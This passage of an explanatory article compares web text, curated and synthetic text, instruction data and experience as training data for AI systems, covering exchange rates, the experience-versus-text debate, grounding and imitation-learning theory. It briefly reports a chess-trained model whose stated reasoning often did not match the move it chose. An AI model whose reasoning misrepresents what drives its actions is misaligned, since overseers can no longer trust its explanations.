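# Whether experience, curated text and instruction data are interchangeable for training AI systems

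## The kinds of training data and what "interchangeable" would mean

Training data are the material from which an AI system learns. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, learns mostly from text that people wrote for other people, such as web pages, books and computer code. Developers also train it on text that they filtered or had another model write, on example questions with good answers, and on the record of its own attempts at tasks. These materials differ in price and supply. Good text is finite and expensive to select, model-written text depends on the model that writes it, and practice requires tasks and a way to score the results. A developer short of one kind would like to substitute another. People disagree about how far this can work, partly because some researchers claim that AI must now move on from human text to experience. The question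 applies to values as well as skill, since a model that has read a great deal about honest conduct may or may not end up like one that developers rewarded for honest conduct.

### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of general text. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a period of cleaner data,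 adjusted learning rates and longer documents. The last stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers word by word, and continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

Two objectives cover all of this. Write θ for the parameters and P_θ for the probabilities they produce. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT all maximise the log-probability of given text:

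> average over texts x in the data of: log P_θ(x₁) + log P_θ(x₂ | x₁) + log P_θ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the sum rises as the model gives the text a higher probability. In SFT the text is a request followed by an answer, and the sum includes only the answer's tokens. This objective needs only text and has no term for success. A chess model trained this way on recorded games maximises the likelihood of the moves that people played, as *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out, rather than its chance of winning.

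Reinforcement learning maximises something else:

> average over tasks x in the data, and over attempts y that the model itself samples, of: r(x, y)

Here r is a score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also subtract a commonly used penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The inputs are tasks and a scorer, and the model being trained produces the answers. Each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The algorithm they use, GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for each task and compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the update favours that attempt over the other three. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. This kind of RL therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds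 sometimes.

### The kinds of data

A web corpus is a large body of text collected from the internet and not written for training. Curated text is text that someone selected, filtered or rewrote to make better training material. For the chess model *CHSM8* (2026), filtering by rating, time control and game quality cut the archive of the website Lichess from 7.95 billion games to 1.07 billion. Synthetic text comes from a model, which either writes from scratch or rewords existing documents. Instruction data are pairs of a request and a good answer, written by people or models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had a large general-purpose model explain 15,000 positions and trained a small chess model on the explanations that passed a check for illegal moves and mistakes.

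A demonstration is a recorded example of desired behaviour that the learner trains to imitate. Experience is data the learner generates by acting in a physical or digital environment and observing the results. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned solely by playing against itself, is among the purest examples of learning from experience.

These classes overlap. A grandmaster's game is part of a web corpus when a developer scrapes it, and a demonstration when a chess model is trained to copy the moves. A learner's successful attempts start as experience and become demonstrations if the developer saves them and runs SFT on them. Researchers therefore also sort data by provenance, meaning who or what produced them. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, and data from any other source are off-policy. Ordinary distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is off-policy.

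### One chess lesson in four forms

In a simple chess position, White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook on a1. Black has a king on g8, pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on d8. It is White's move. If White's rook takes the undefended pawn on a7, Black's rook moves to d1 and gives checkmate, because White's rook was the only piece guarding the first rank and White's own pawns block the king's escape. Playing h3 instead gives the king a way out and removes the danger.

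| Form | What the data contain | Producer | Did the learner's moves decide what it saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game record | Rook takes a7, rook to d1 mate, Black wins | Two other players | No |
| Textbook paragraph | A king behind three unmoved pawns is open to mate on the first rank; make an escape square before the rook leaves | An author | No |
| Question with its answer | Should White take on a7? No, Black mates on d1; play h3 first | A teacher or a program | No |
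| The learner's own game | The learner takes on a7, Black mates, the score is 0 | The learner and an opponent | Yes |

The four rows hold different information, although a person might call them the same lesson. The game record gives no reason and no better move. Bhaskar and colleagues note that expert traces usually pair positions with moves and leave out explanations. A model that imitates the whole record will also learn to make White's mistake. The paragraph gives the general rule but no position to apply it to. The learner's own game contains neither the rule nor the better move, only a zero at the end. The learner can't infer much from that zero until it has other games in which it happened to play h3.

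The lost game is still relevant to the learner. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of its training methods, compares RL to playing chess without a coach, and learning from an expert's outputs to watching a grandmaster. The grandmaster's moves are excellent, but they come in positions that a novice will rarely reach. In its own games, the learner plays from exactly the positions that its habits lead to.

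### Four properties that change together

Replacing one kind of data in the table with another can change four things at once. The first is content, meaning what the data are about and what they reveal. The second is format, such as running prose, question and answer, or a bare list of moves. The third is the producer, which may be a person, a stronger model, a program or the learner itself. The fourth is whether the learner's own actions determined what it saw. Most disputes about training data are about which of these four explains a difference in results, and a comparison that lets all four vary cannot settle them.

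Differences in the amount of data can also distort these comparisons. Researchers had often reported that skills from RL carry over to new kinds of problem better than skills from SFT. Much of that gap seems to have come from RL having more data, not from its use of the learner's own actions. Hou and colleagues noticed that in a typical comparison RL trains on eight attempts per problem while SFT trains on one answer. When they gave SFT as many rollouts as RL had used, about 138,000 in all and most of them wrong, it did about as well as RL on reasoning tests outside mathematics.

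Format is easier to isolate, though never perfectly. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned ordinary documents into questions with answers, took at least 80 percent of each answer directly from the source document, and kept the number of training tokens equal. This holds content nearly fixed, although the pipeline also selects the better parts of each document. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared several kinds of chess training data at 15 million tokens each, followed by the same amount of RL. The model trained on positions paired with the best move later proposed a legal move 93 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the model trained on a wordy, programmatically written search through the possible moves. These two datasets differ in content as well as format, since most of the words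 in the verbal search are stock phrases that the model soon memorises and that teach it no chess.

### Exchange rates

An exchange rate can measure how interchangeable two kinds of training data are. If training one copy of a model on n units of data A raises its test score as much as training another copy on m units of data B, one unit of A is worth m/n units of B. The idea goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much extra data a model trained from scratch would need to match one that had already been trained on a large body of text, and called this amount the effective data transferred.

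Three outcomes are possible when B stands in for A. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Gain wanted | Units of A needed | Units of B, steady rate | Units of B, worsening rate | Units of B, levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 points | 20 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| 15 points | 30 | 90 | 600 | No amount suffices |

With a steady rate, one unit of A is always worth three units of B, so the choice between them depends on price. With a worsening rate, one unit of A is worth three units of B at first, then six, then twenty, so B becomes a poor replacement as the amount of A to be replaced grows. In the last column, B stops helping somewhere between 10 and 15 points. The three columns have the same first row, so an experiment that stops at a gain of 5 points cannot show which column applies.

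Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured a real case, in which the replacement for fresh text was the same text again, either repeated or paraphrased. If D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, the model learns as if from D + ηD′ fresh tokens. The factor η runs from 1, a perfect substitute, down to 0. They found that it shrinks as D′ grows:

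> η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R)), where r = D′/D

However much D′ the developer adds, it never counts for more than R times the fresh text. If R were 4 (an invented value), four further passes over the text would count as about 2.5 fresh copies, and forty as about 4. Each further pass adds less, until more passes add almost nothing, so the second and third outcomes can both occur on one curve. In their fits, R was lower for larger models and for models with more fresh text per parameter. The largest model they trained had 600 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

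For transfer from one kind of text to another, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines the "transfer gap" as the part of a task that pretraining would fail to cover even with unlimited pretraining data.

The exchange rate also depends on what one counts. Thinking Machines started from a model that scored 60 percent on a mathematics competition and wanted 70. With on-policy training, in which a stronger model graded the learner's own attempts token by token, that took about 77,000 prompts. With off-policy training, SFT on a stronger model's answers, the company estimated that the total would have to rise from 400,000 prompts to about 2 million. Each on-policy prompt thus replaced around 21 off-policy prompts. On-policy training also used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the stronger model's answers is counted. The off-policy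 estimate is extrapolated from a trend, so these ratios give the order of magnitude at best.

The phrase "the same model" matters in the definition because how much a model gains from training examples can depend on what it already knows. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on whole games but left every reply to a check out of the objective, so the models read those moves but did not learn to predict them. When they later put the replies back, the models, which already knew the rest of chess, reached a set level of skill at escaping check with less than 1 percent of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needed. The figure is 3 to 7.5 percent if it includes the steps spent restarting training.

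### Complements

An exchange rate applies only if one kind of data can replace the other. Some kinds are what economists call complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the invented example, 10 units of A gain 5 points, and so do 30 units of B. If the two were substitutes at a steady rate, using both would equal 20 units of A and gain 10 points. If using both gains 18 points, they are complements, and a developer who replaces all the A with B loses the extra gain even though the exchange rate looked fair.

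Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects across 52 published language models. Combining code with mathematics or scientific text was associated with better results than the separate contributions predicted, while combining mathematics with books was associated with worse. These are correlations among models that also differed in other ways. Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models to test their estimates, but they chose the mixtures based on each source's separate effect, so the pairings still haven't been tested experimentally.

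Experience has several parts, and the benefit of adding more of one can depend on how much there is of another. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, split RL data into environments (the tools, websites or code repositories in which a model acts), tasks, and repeated attempts at each task. Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. Adding attempts at the same tasks brought the least gain in every setting they tried. Anyone who claims that a given amount of text is equivalent to a given amount of experience therefore has to specify whether the experience grew in environments, tasks or attempts.

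### The answer depends on the test

Marosi and Antal's chess models show that a substitution can succeed by one measure and fail by another. One model was trained without any examples of replies to a check. When only legal replies were compared, it ranked the move actually played first in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. By that measure, the rest of its training data almost made up for the missing examples. But the model had not learned that a check must be answered, and it put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for the fully trained model.

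Patel and colleagues found the same thing with language. Training on their question-and-answer data gave 33 percent accuracy on a benchmark of general questions, compared with 24 percent for the original documents at equal length. They concede that ordinary pretraining would probably still be better at predicting ordinary text. Whether the two kinds of data are interchangeable, and which is better, therefore depends on whether the model is meant to answer questions or predict text.

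This is why values need their own tests. Dionisopoulos and colleagues scaled up training on two of their chess datasets, one of single best moves and one of best lines several moves long, and after RL the two models played about equally well. But the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that had little to do with the move it then chose, while the other's reasoning mostly matched its play. A developer who looked only at move quality would have called the datasets interchangeable and missed a difference in whether the model's stated reasoning could be trusted.

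## Arguments from principle for experience, for text and for designed data

Exchange rates like those above come mostly from small models and particular tests. Researchers have also argued from general principles about what future systems will need, and some have founded companies on their conclusions. Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026). Both men think systems built on human text will fall short of the intelligence they want to build, though for different reasons. Many researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver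 departs to found AI startup*.

### The case for experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue for experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think developers have used up most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will. More human data wouldn't be enough anyway, because it wouldn't include proofs that nobody has found yet. Relying on human judges also limits the model, because if an expert scores an answer by how good it looks, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Model-written text helps only for a while, since "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". They conclude that the data must improve as the learner does, and that data from experience do. For example, AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, started from about a hundred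 thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

The last step holds only while the environment has something harder left for the learner to do. Practice on a fixed set of tasks also runs out. Under the group-scoring method described earlier, a model learns nothing more from a task once all its attempts succeed. Chess self-play avoids this because the opponent improves too, but most environments have no such opponent. This limit is one reason Silver and Sutton want learners to leave simulators for the real world.

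Silver and Sutton describe four ways in which a system that learns from experience would differ from a chatbot. It would learn from one long stream of events instead of separate conversations, so a health assistant could follow someone's sleep for months and find out which advice had worked. It could act outside dialogue, for example by running code or operating a telescope. Its rewards would be grounded, meaning that they measure what happened rather than what an expert expected. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who ate the cake, not from an expert who only read the recipe. Finally, it would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each possible action would lead to. Silver and Sutton think a system trained only to reproduce human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. If it were trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem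 by spirits, and more text from the same period would not correct it. People got past such ideas by running experiments.

The person eating the cake is still a source of human data. Silver and Sutton accept this in a footnote, where they say that experience and human data are "not exact opposites" because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They care that people react to something the learner did.

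People also have to supply the goals. Heart rate, profit and exam results are all grounded signals, but they don't determine which of them are worth pursuing. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that combines signals to suit a user's goal and changes when users are unhappy with the results. They hope a little human feedback could steer a great deal of practice this way, but concede that it would not guarantee perfect alignment. Even on their account, then, a system that learns its skills from experience instead of human text still needs human judgement for its values.

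In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with much of this but denies that it is a reason to avoid starting with text. An RL attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single score, from which, he says, the model learns about one bit. Nobody could train a system from nothing to write a working application with so little feedback. Imitating people gets it to the point where some attempts succeed. Patel borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels, which will run out but which industry needed to reach anything better. The Go program AlphaGo, which started from human games, was superhuman, and AlphaZero, which started without them, was better still. Patel takes this to mean that at a large enough scale human data stop mattering much but do no harm. If he is right, text and experience are complements, at least until someone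 finds a way to start without text.

Sutton rejected the idea when Patel put it to him in the interview *Richard Sutton*. He argued that a prior is a first guess at some truth, and that next-token prediction contains no truth about the right thing to say, only about what people did say. This seems too strong, because once RL begins there is a score, and habits learned from text can be good or bad first guesses about what will score well. Sutton also objected on historical grounds. In the essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that methods which exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could begin with human knowledge and switch later, but that in practice they get locked in and lose. Experiments can help test that claim.

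Sutton also appeals to animals, which learn by trying things and seeing the results. He says that squirrels, for example, don't go to school. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's answer that animals do not start from scratch, because evolution has already shaped their brains. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy describes language models as "ghosts" that developers train to imitate what people put on the internet, since nobody is rerunning evolution. If so, text may give a language model part of what evolution gave the squirrel, and the comparison with animals does not show that a learner can succeed with neither.

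Experience is also harder to gather where mistakes do serious damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a discussion between Silver and physicists about whether an AI could learn to control the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an error would send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that RL works well when trials are fast and cost almost nothing, as in Go, and that even harmless physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that RL suits areas where a learner can make small mistakes and use them to avoid large ones. A chess program can lose a million games overnight, so the amount of practice that can replace a given amount of reading in chess may be a poor guide to the amount needed for particle accelerators.

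### How much the senses carry

LeCun's argument is about the content of data and does not require the learner to act. It begins with a calculation, which Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports (Gamble's venture fund has invested in AMI Labs). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

> 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 1,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

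The text used to pretrain a large language model also comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A small child has therefore taken in about as much data through sight as the largest models have from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them, because one second of looking at a room is almost the same as the next. LeCun concedes this, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, but argues that video is dense with information about how the world works. Blind children are another difficulty, since they grow up intelligent without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun raising their case himself and pointing to touch.

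Studies of children suggest that the learner matters at least as much as the data. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read. Children need many orders of magnitude less language than models do, which fits LeCun's view that they get something important from sources other than language. But children's learning also accelerates, while models gain at a constant proportional rate, even when they train on speech addressed to children. Frank suggests that this may be because children use their input more and more efficiently. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained models to match words with video from cameras that children wore. The models improved far faster with more data when their visual component had trained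 on internet images than when it had trained on the children's video. For current methods, then, a child's visual experience is less useful for training than a large collection of web images.

The part of LeCun's case that still holds is that people leave much of what they know out of text. Someone who lets go of a pen balanced on a hand knows that it will fall, though not in which direction, and rarely writes this down. LeCun wants models to learn from video to predict what is predictable, such as the fall, in an abstract representation that omits unpredictable details. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. Sutton makes a similar exception for mathematics because its consequences can be computed, while those of the physical world have to be learned. Neither man's view of the physical world therefore implies that text should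 fail in mathematics or coding, so the success of language models at proofs and programs is not evidence against either view.

### The case for text

People who expect more from text argue that predicting it well requires a model to represent what the text describes. A chess game record lists moves without showing the board, but a model that tracks where the pieces stand will predict the next move better than one that has learned only which moves tend to follow which. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective story that ends by naming the murderer. To predict that name, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. Since people write about nearly everything that matters to them, proponents conclude that lowering the prediction error far enough should force a model to represent most of the human world.

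Sutton replied in the interview that such a model mimics people, who have a world model, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel considers this largely a dispute about wording, since the practical issue is whether a model of people helps a system learn about the world. Much of what people write, such as game records, laboratory notebooks and logs of crashed programs, also contains actions followed by their results, and a model has to predict the results in order to predict the text.

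However, this argument doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. Marosi and Antal's chess models were trained on whole games but didn't learn that a check must be answered. Training to predict teaches a model whatever affects its predictions, and the model can miss a rule even when the surrounding text is plentiful.

A further argument for text concerns how models represent what they learn. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually have representations that are close together. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The reasoning is that a photograph and its caption are both projections of the same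 underlying reality, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, so a good enough learner should recover that reality from either. If the hypothesis is right, developers could use whichever kind of data was cheapest, but the hypothesis itself gives no more reason to choose text than pictures.

Huh and colleagues tested it on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair i, they found the k images nearest to the image in a vision model and the k captions nearest to the caption in a language model, and measured the overlap:

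> score for pair i = (number of items in both sets of neighbours) / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.2 means that two of the ten neighbours match. Stronger language models agreed better with vision models.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairings of the inputs. When they corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, although the distances between them did not match.

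Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that much of the remaining agreement was coarse. Among 1,024 items, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both models match it to some other vehicle. Among millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the text-image score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in similar enlargements. Agreement between text and images held steady if the neighbourhood was always 1 percent of the collection. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by reasoning tests, the models also departed from the trend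 that Huh and colleagues had reported.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence between models' representations as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably. The safest reading is that models learn much the same broad categories from text and images, but different fine detail. Even that is only indirect evidence about whether one can replace the other, because models can behave alike with different representations. Finding out whether captions can replace photographs for a given task requires testing on that task.

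### The grounding objection

Some philosophers and linguists think that no amount of text is enough to teach a system what words mean. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the senses before others can be defined in terms of them.

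The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages to the other. It can manage small talk, but when an islander meets a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Current chatbots answer such questions easily, but the web text they train on contains a great deal about bears that the islanders never mentioned. Most chatbots have also trained on images and on their own practice, so their success doesn't show how much text alone contributed.

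Bender and Koller's other example is easier to turn into an experiment. A model is trained on all the Java code in the world, without any program's inputs or outputs, and must then predict what a program will print. They argue that it can't, since nothing in the code alone shows what running it does. They also acknowledge that real code collections include unit tests, which state the output a given input should produce. A learner might get the meaning of Java from these. This concession matters beyond Java because ordinary text is full of similar material, such as recipes with reviews and repair advice with a note on whether it worked. Whether there is enough of this material, on enough subjects, for a model to learn meaning from it is an empirical question.

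The philosopher David Chalmers, in "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023), disputes the assumption that thought requires senses. A being that had never sensed anything could still think about mathematics, for example, or about its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think or understand. The argument does not resolve a practical problem, which is that such a being might reason perfectly about a bear and still have a poor idea of how fast one runs.

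### The case for designed data

The arguments so far treat text as something people have already written, but a developer can also write, or have a model write, what the learner lacks. One argument for doing this is that web text often leaves out what a learner needs. People write for readers who already know a good deal, so they skip the obvious steps. They write at length about what interests them, and publish results more often than the reasoning behind them. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar complaint about computer code in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). Many files make no sense without other files, much of the code only sets options, and the instructive algorithms sit inside long, badly explained functions. They reasoned that a model, like a person, would find it hard to learn programming from such code.

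In the chess example, a web corpus might contain millions of games but very few explanations of why a king needs an escape square. A designer could produce ten thousand positions where the escape square matters, explain each one, check the answers with a chess program and put the easy ones first. A model would learn more from each token, so a smaller model should reach the same level with less text.

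The case for designed data depends on the designer knowing what the learner needs. That is reasonable for elementary chess or programming, because generations of teachers have worked out what to teach beginners. But nobody can write the textbook for material at the limits of what people know. Sutton and Khurram Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner's approximations need constant updating. If so, text generated from a model's present knowledge would lack the surprises the learner most needs.

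Much designed text comes from a stronger model, so another worry is that the learner may pick up the answers without the ability that produced them. A strong chess program may choose a move because of something twelve moves later. A small model can memorise the move without being able to calculate why it works, and will fail when one pawn stands elsewhere. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters liked the results. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

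Supporters of designed data can respond by including the working along with the answer, or by having the stronger model correct the learner's own attempts, as Thinking Machines did. The second method also weakens Silver and Sutton's objection, which was to a static procedure. If a teacher writes new lessons in response to each round of mistakes, the data improve with the learner, at least until the learner catches up with the teacher. The remaining dispute is whether the learner needs a world to act in or only feedback from a teacher.

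### What experiments could decide

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Does a start from human text lower the level that a learner finally reaches? One copy could begin with text and another without it, and both could practise until they stop improving. Sutton expects the text-trained copy to lose in the end. Patel expects it to get there sooner and to lose little.
- Does the learner have to choose its own actions? If one model acts and a second trains on the recording, both see the same events. An advantage for the first on new tasks would have to come from acting.
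- Can a text-trained model predict the results of actions in an environment that no text describes? Sutton and LeCun expect it to do badly until it has practised or watched.
- How much text, if any, replaces an hour of video or robot practice? The grounding objection implies that for some tasks the replacement levels off, however much text a developer adds.
- Does designed text stop helping as the learner improves? Researchers could hold the writing procedure fixed for one model and revise it after each round of mistakes for another.
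- Do a teacher's answers improve performance on problems that those answers do not cover, or only on similar ones?
- If one model has read why honesty matters and another has received rewards for honest answers, which stays honest in a new situation where a lie would score better? Skill tests cannot settle this, because both models may know perfectly well what an honest answer would be.

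## What formal results say about imitation, interaction and generated data

Researchers have proved theorems that answer simplified versions of some of these questions. Several seem to contradict each other or what happens in practice, usually because of what they assume about the learner and the expert.

### How mistakes compound

When a learner that copies an expert acts by itself, its mistakes take it to situations that the expert never met, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1 point, and that the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. Then:

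> learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner can lose up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra points on average. Suppose all the disagreements fall on the first step. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps then means that the learner gets the first step wrong in one run out of ten. If it never recovers, it loses 100 points in each of those runs, which is an average of 10 points across all runs.

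Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner trains on the expert's runs and then attempts the task itself. The expert goes through the situations that the learner reached and gives the right action for each one. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself is ε, a different bound applies:

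> learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same numbers give an extra cost of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points instead of 10. If the expert needs five costly steps to repair the damage, u is 5 and the extra cost is 0.5. But some mistakes can't be repaired, as in the earlier chess example, where no expert could save White after the rook takes the pawn on a7. In tasks like that, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. An error rate of 0.001 may also be harder to reach in the situations the learner gets into than in the expert's.

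DAgger helps answer the question of substitution because it changes only one of the four properties. The expert still produces every answer, but the learner's actions determine which situations the expert responds to. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A simple controller that copied a human driver kept falling off, and more laps by the human did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, a controller that copied an expert program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before it reached them and its runs contained no example of getting unstuck. For these controllers, additional demonstrations of the same kind could not replace corrections.

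### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked instead at how the error falls as demonstrations accumulate, and found that plain imitation can do much better than people had thought. They assume that the learner maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also the objective of pretraining and SFT. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and some setting of those parameters must reproduce the expert exactly. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

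> expert's expected score − learner's expected score ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the highest possible score for a whole run, and |Π| is the number of policies (ways of choosing actions) that the learner can represent. The length of the task does not appear in the formula, so if a task is worth one point however long it is, a longer version needs no more demonstrations. If every step is worth up to a point, R equals T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T instead of T².

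The proof uses p, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The two act identically until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's runs are enough to estimate it. The learner therefore loses at most R × p. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, p can be as high as 0.1, so the bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10 points, the same as the older one. Foster and colleagues go beyond the older result by showing that p shrinks with more demonstrations at a rate that doesn't depend on the task's length. They also prove that, under these assumptions, no method of learning from corrections can improve on this in general.

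Much real imitation does not meet these assumptions. The kart controller was a simple linear formula, which presumably could not represent a human driver. When no setting of the parameters fits the expert, the penalty for length can return. It can also return when the expert is inconsistent, as human writers are. In the worst case, with every step scored, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with T² again, and corrections from the expert do not prevent this.

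In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer runs did not make the imitator noticeably worse at a simulated walking task or an Atari game, where it had the same network design as the expert. But in a task that required closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse on longer strings. A longer string needs a more complex expert, so the imitator had more to learn.

They also constructed cases where interaction still helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner limited to recordings has to master the pattern, while one that can ask the expert for corrections only has to learn the easy repair. In another, the learner could immediately tell which of two experts it is copying from a situation that the expert never enters, but it can only find that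 situation by exploring. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, but the Mario controller also lacked a repair that the expert never needed to make.

### Watching actions and taking them

Foster and colleagues assume that the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on. A different problem arises when the expert knows something that isn't in the data. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

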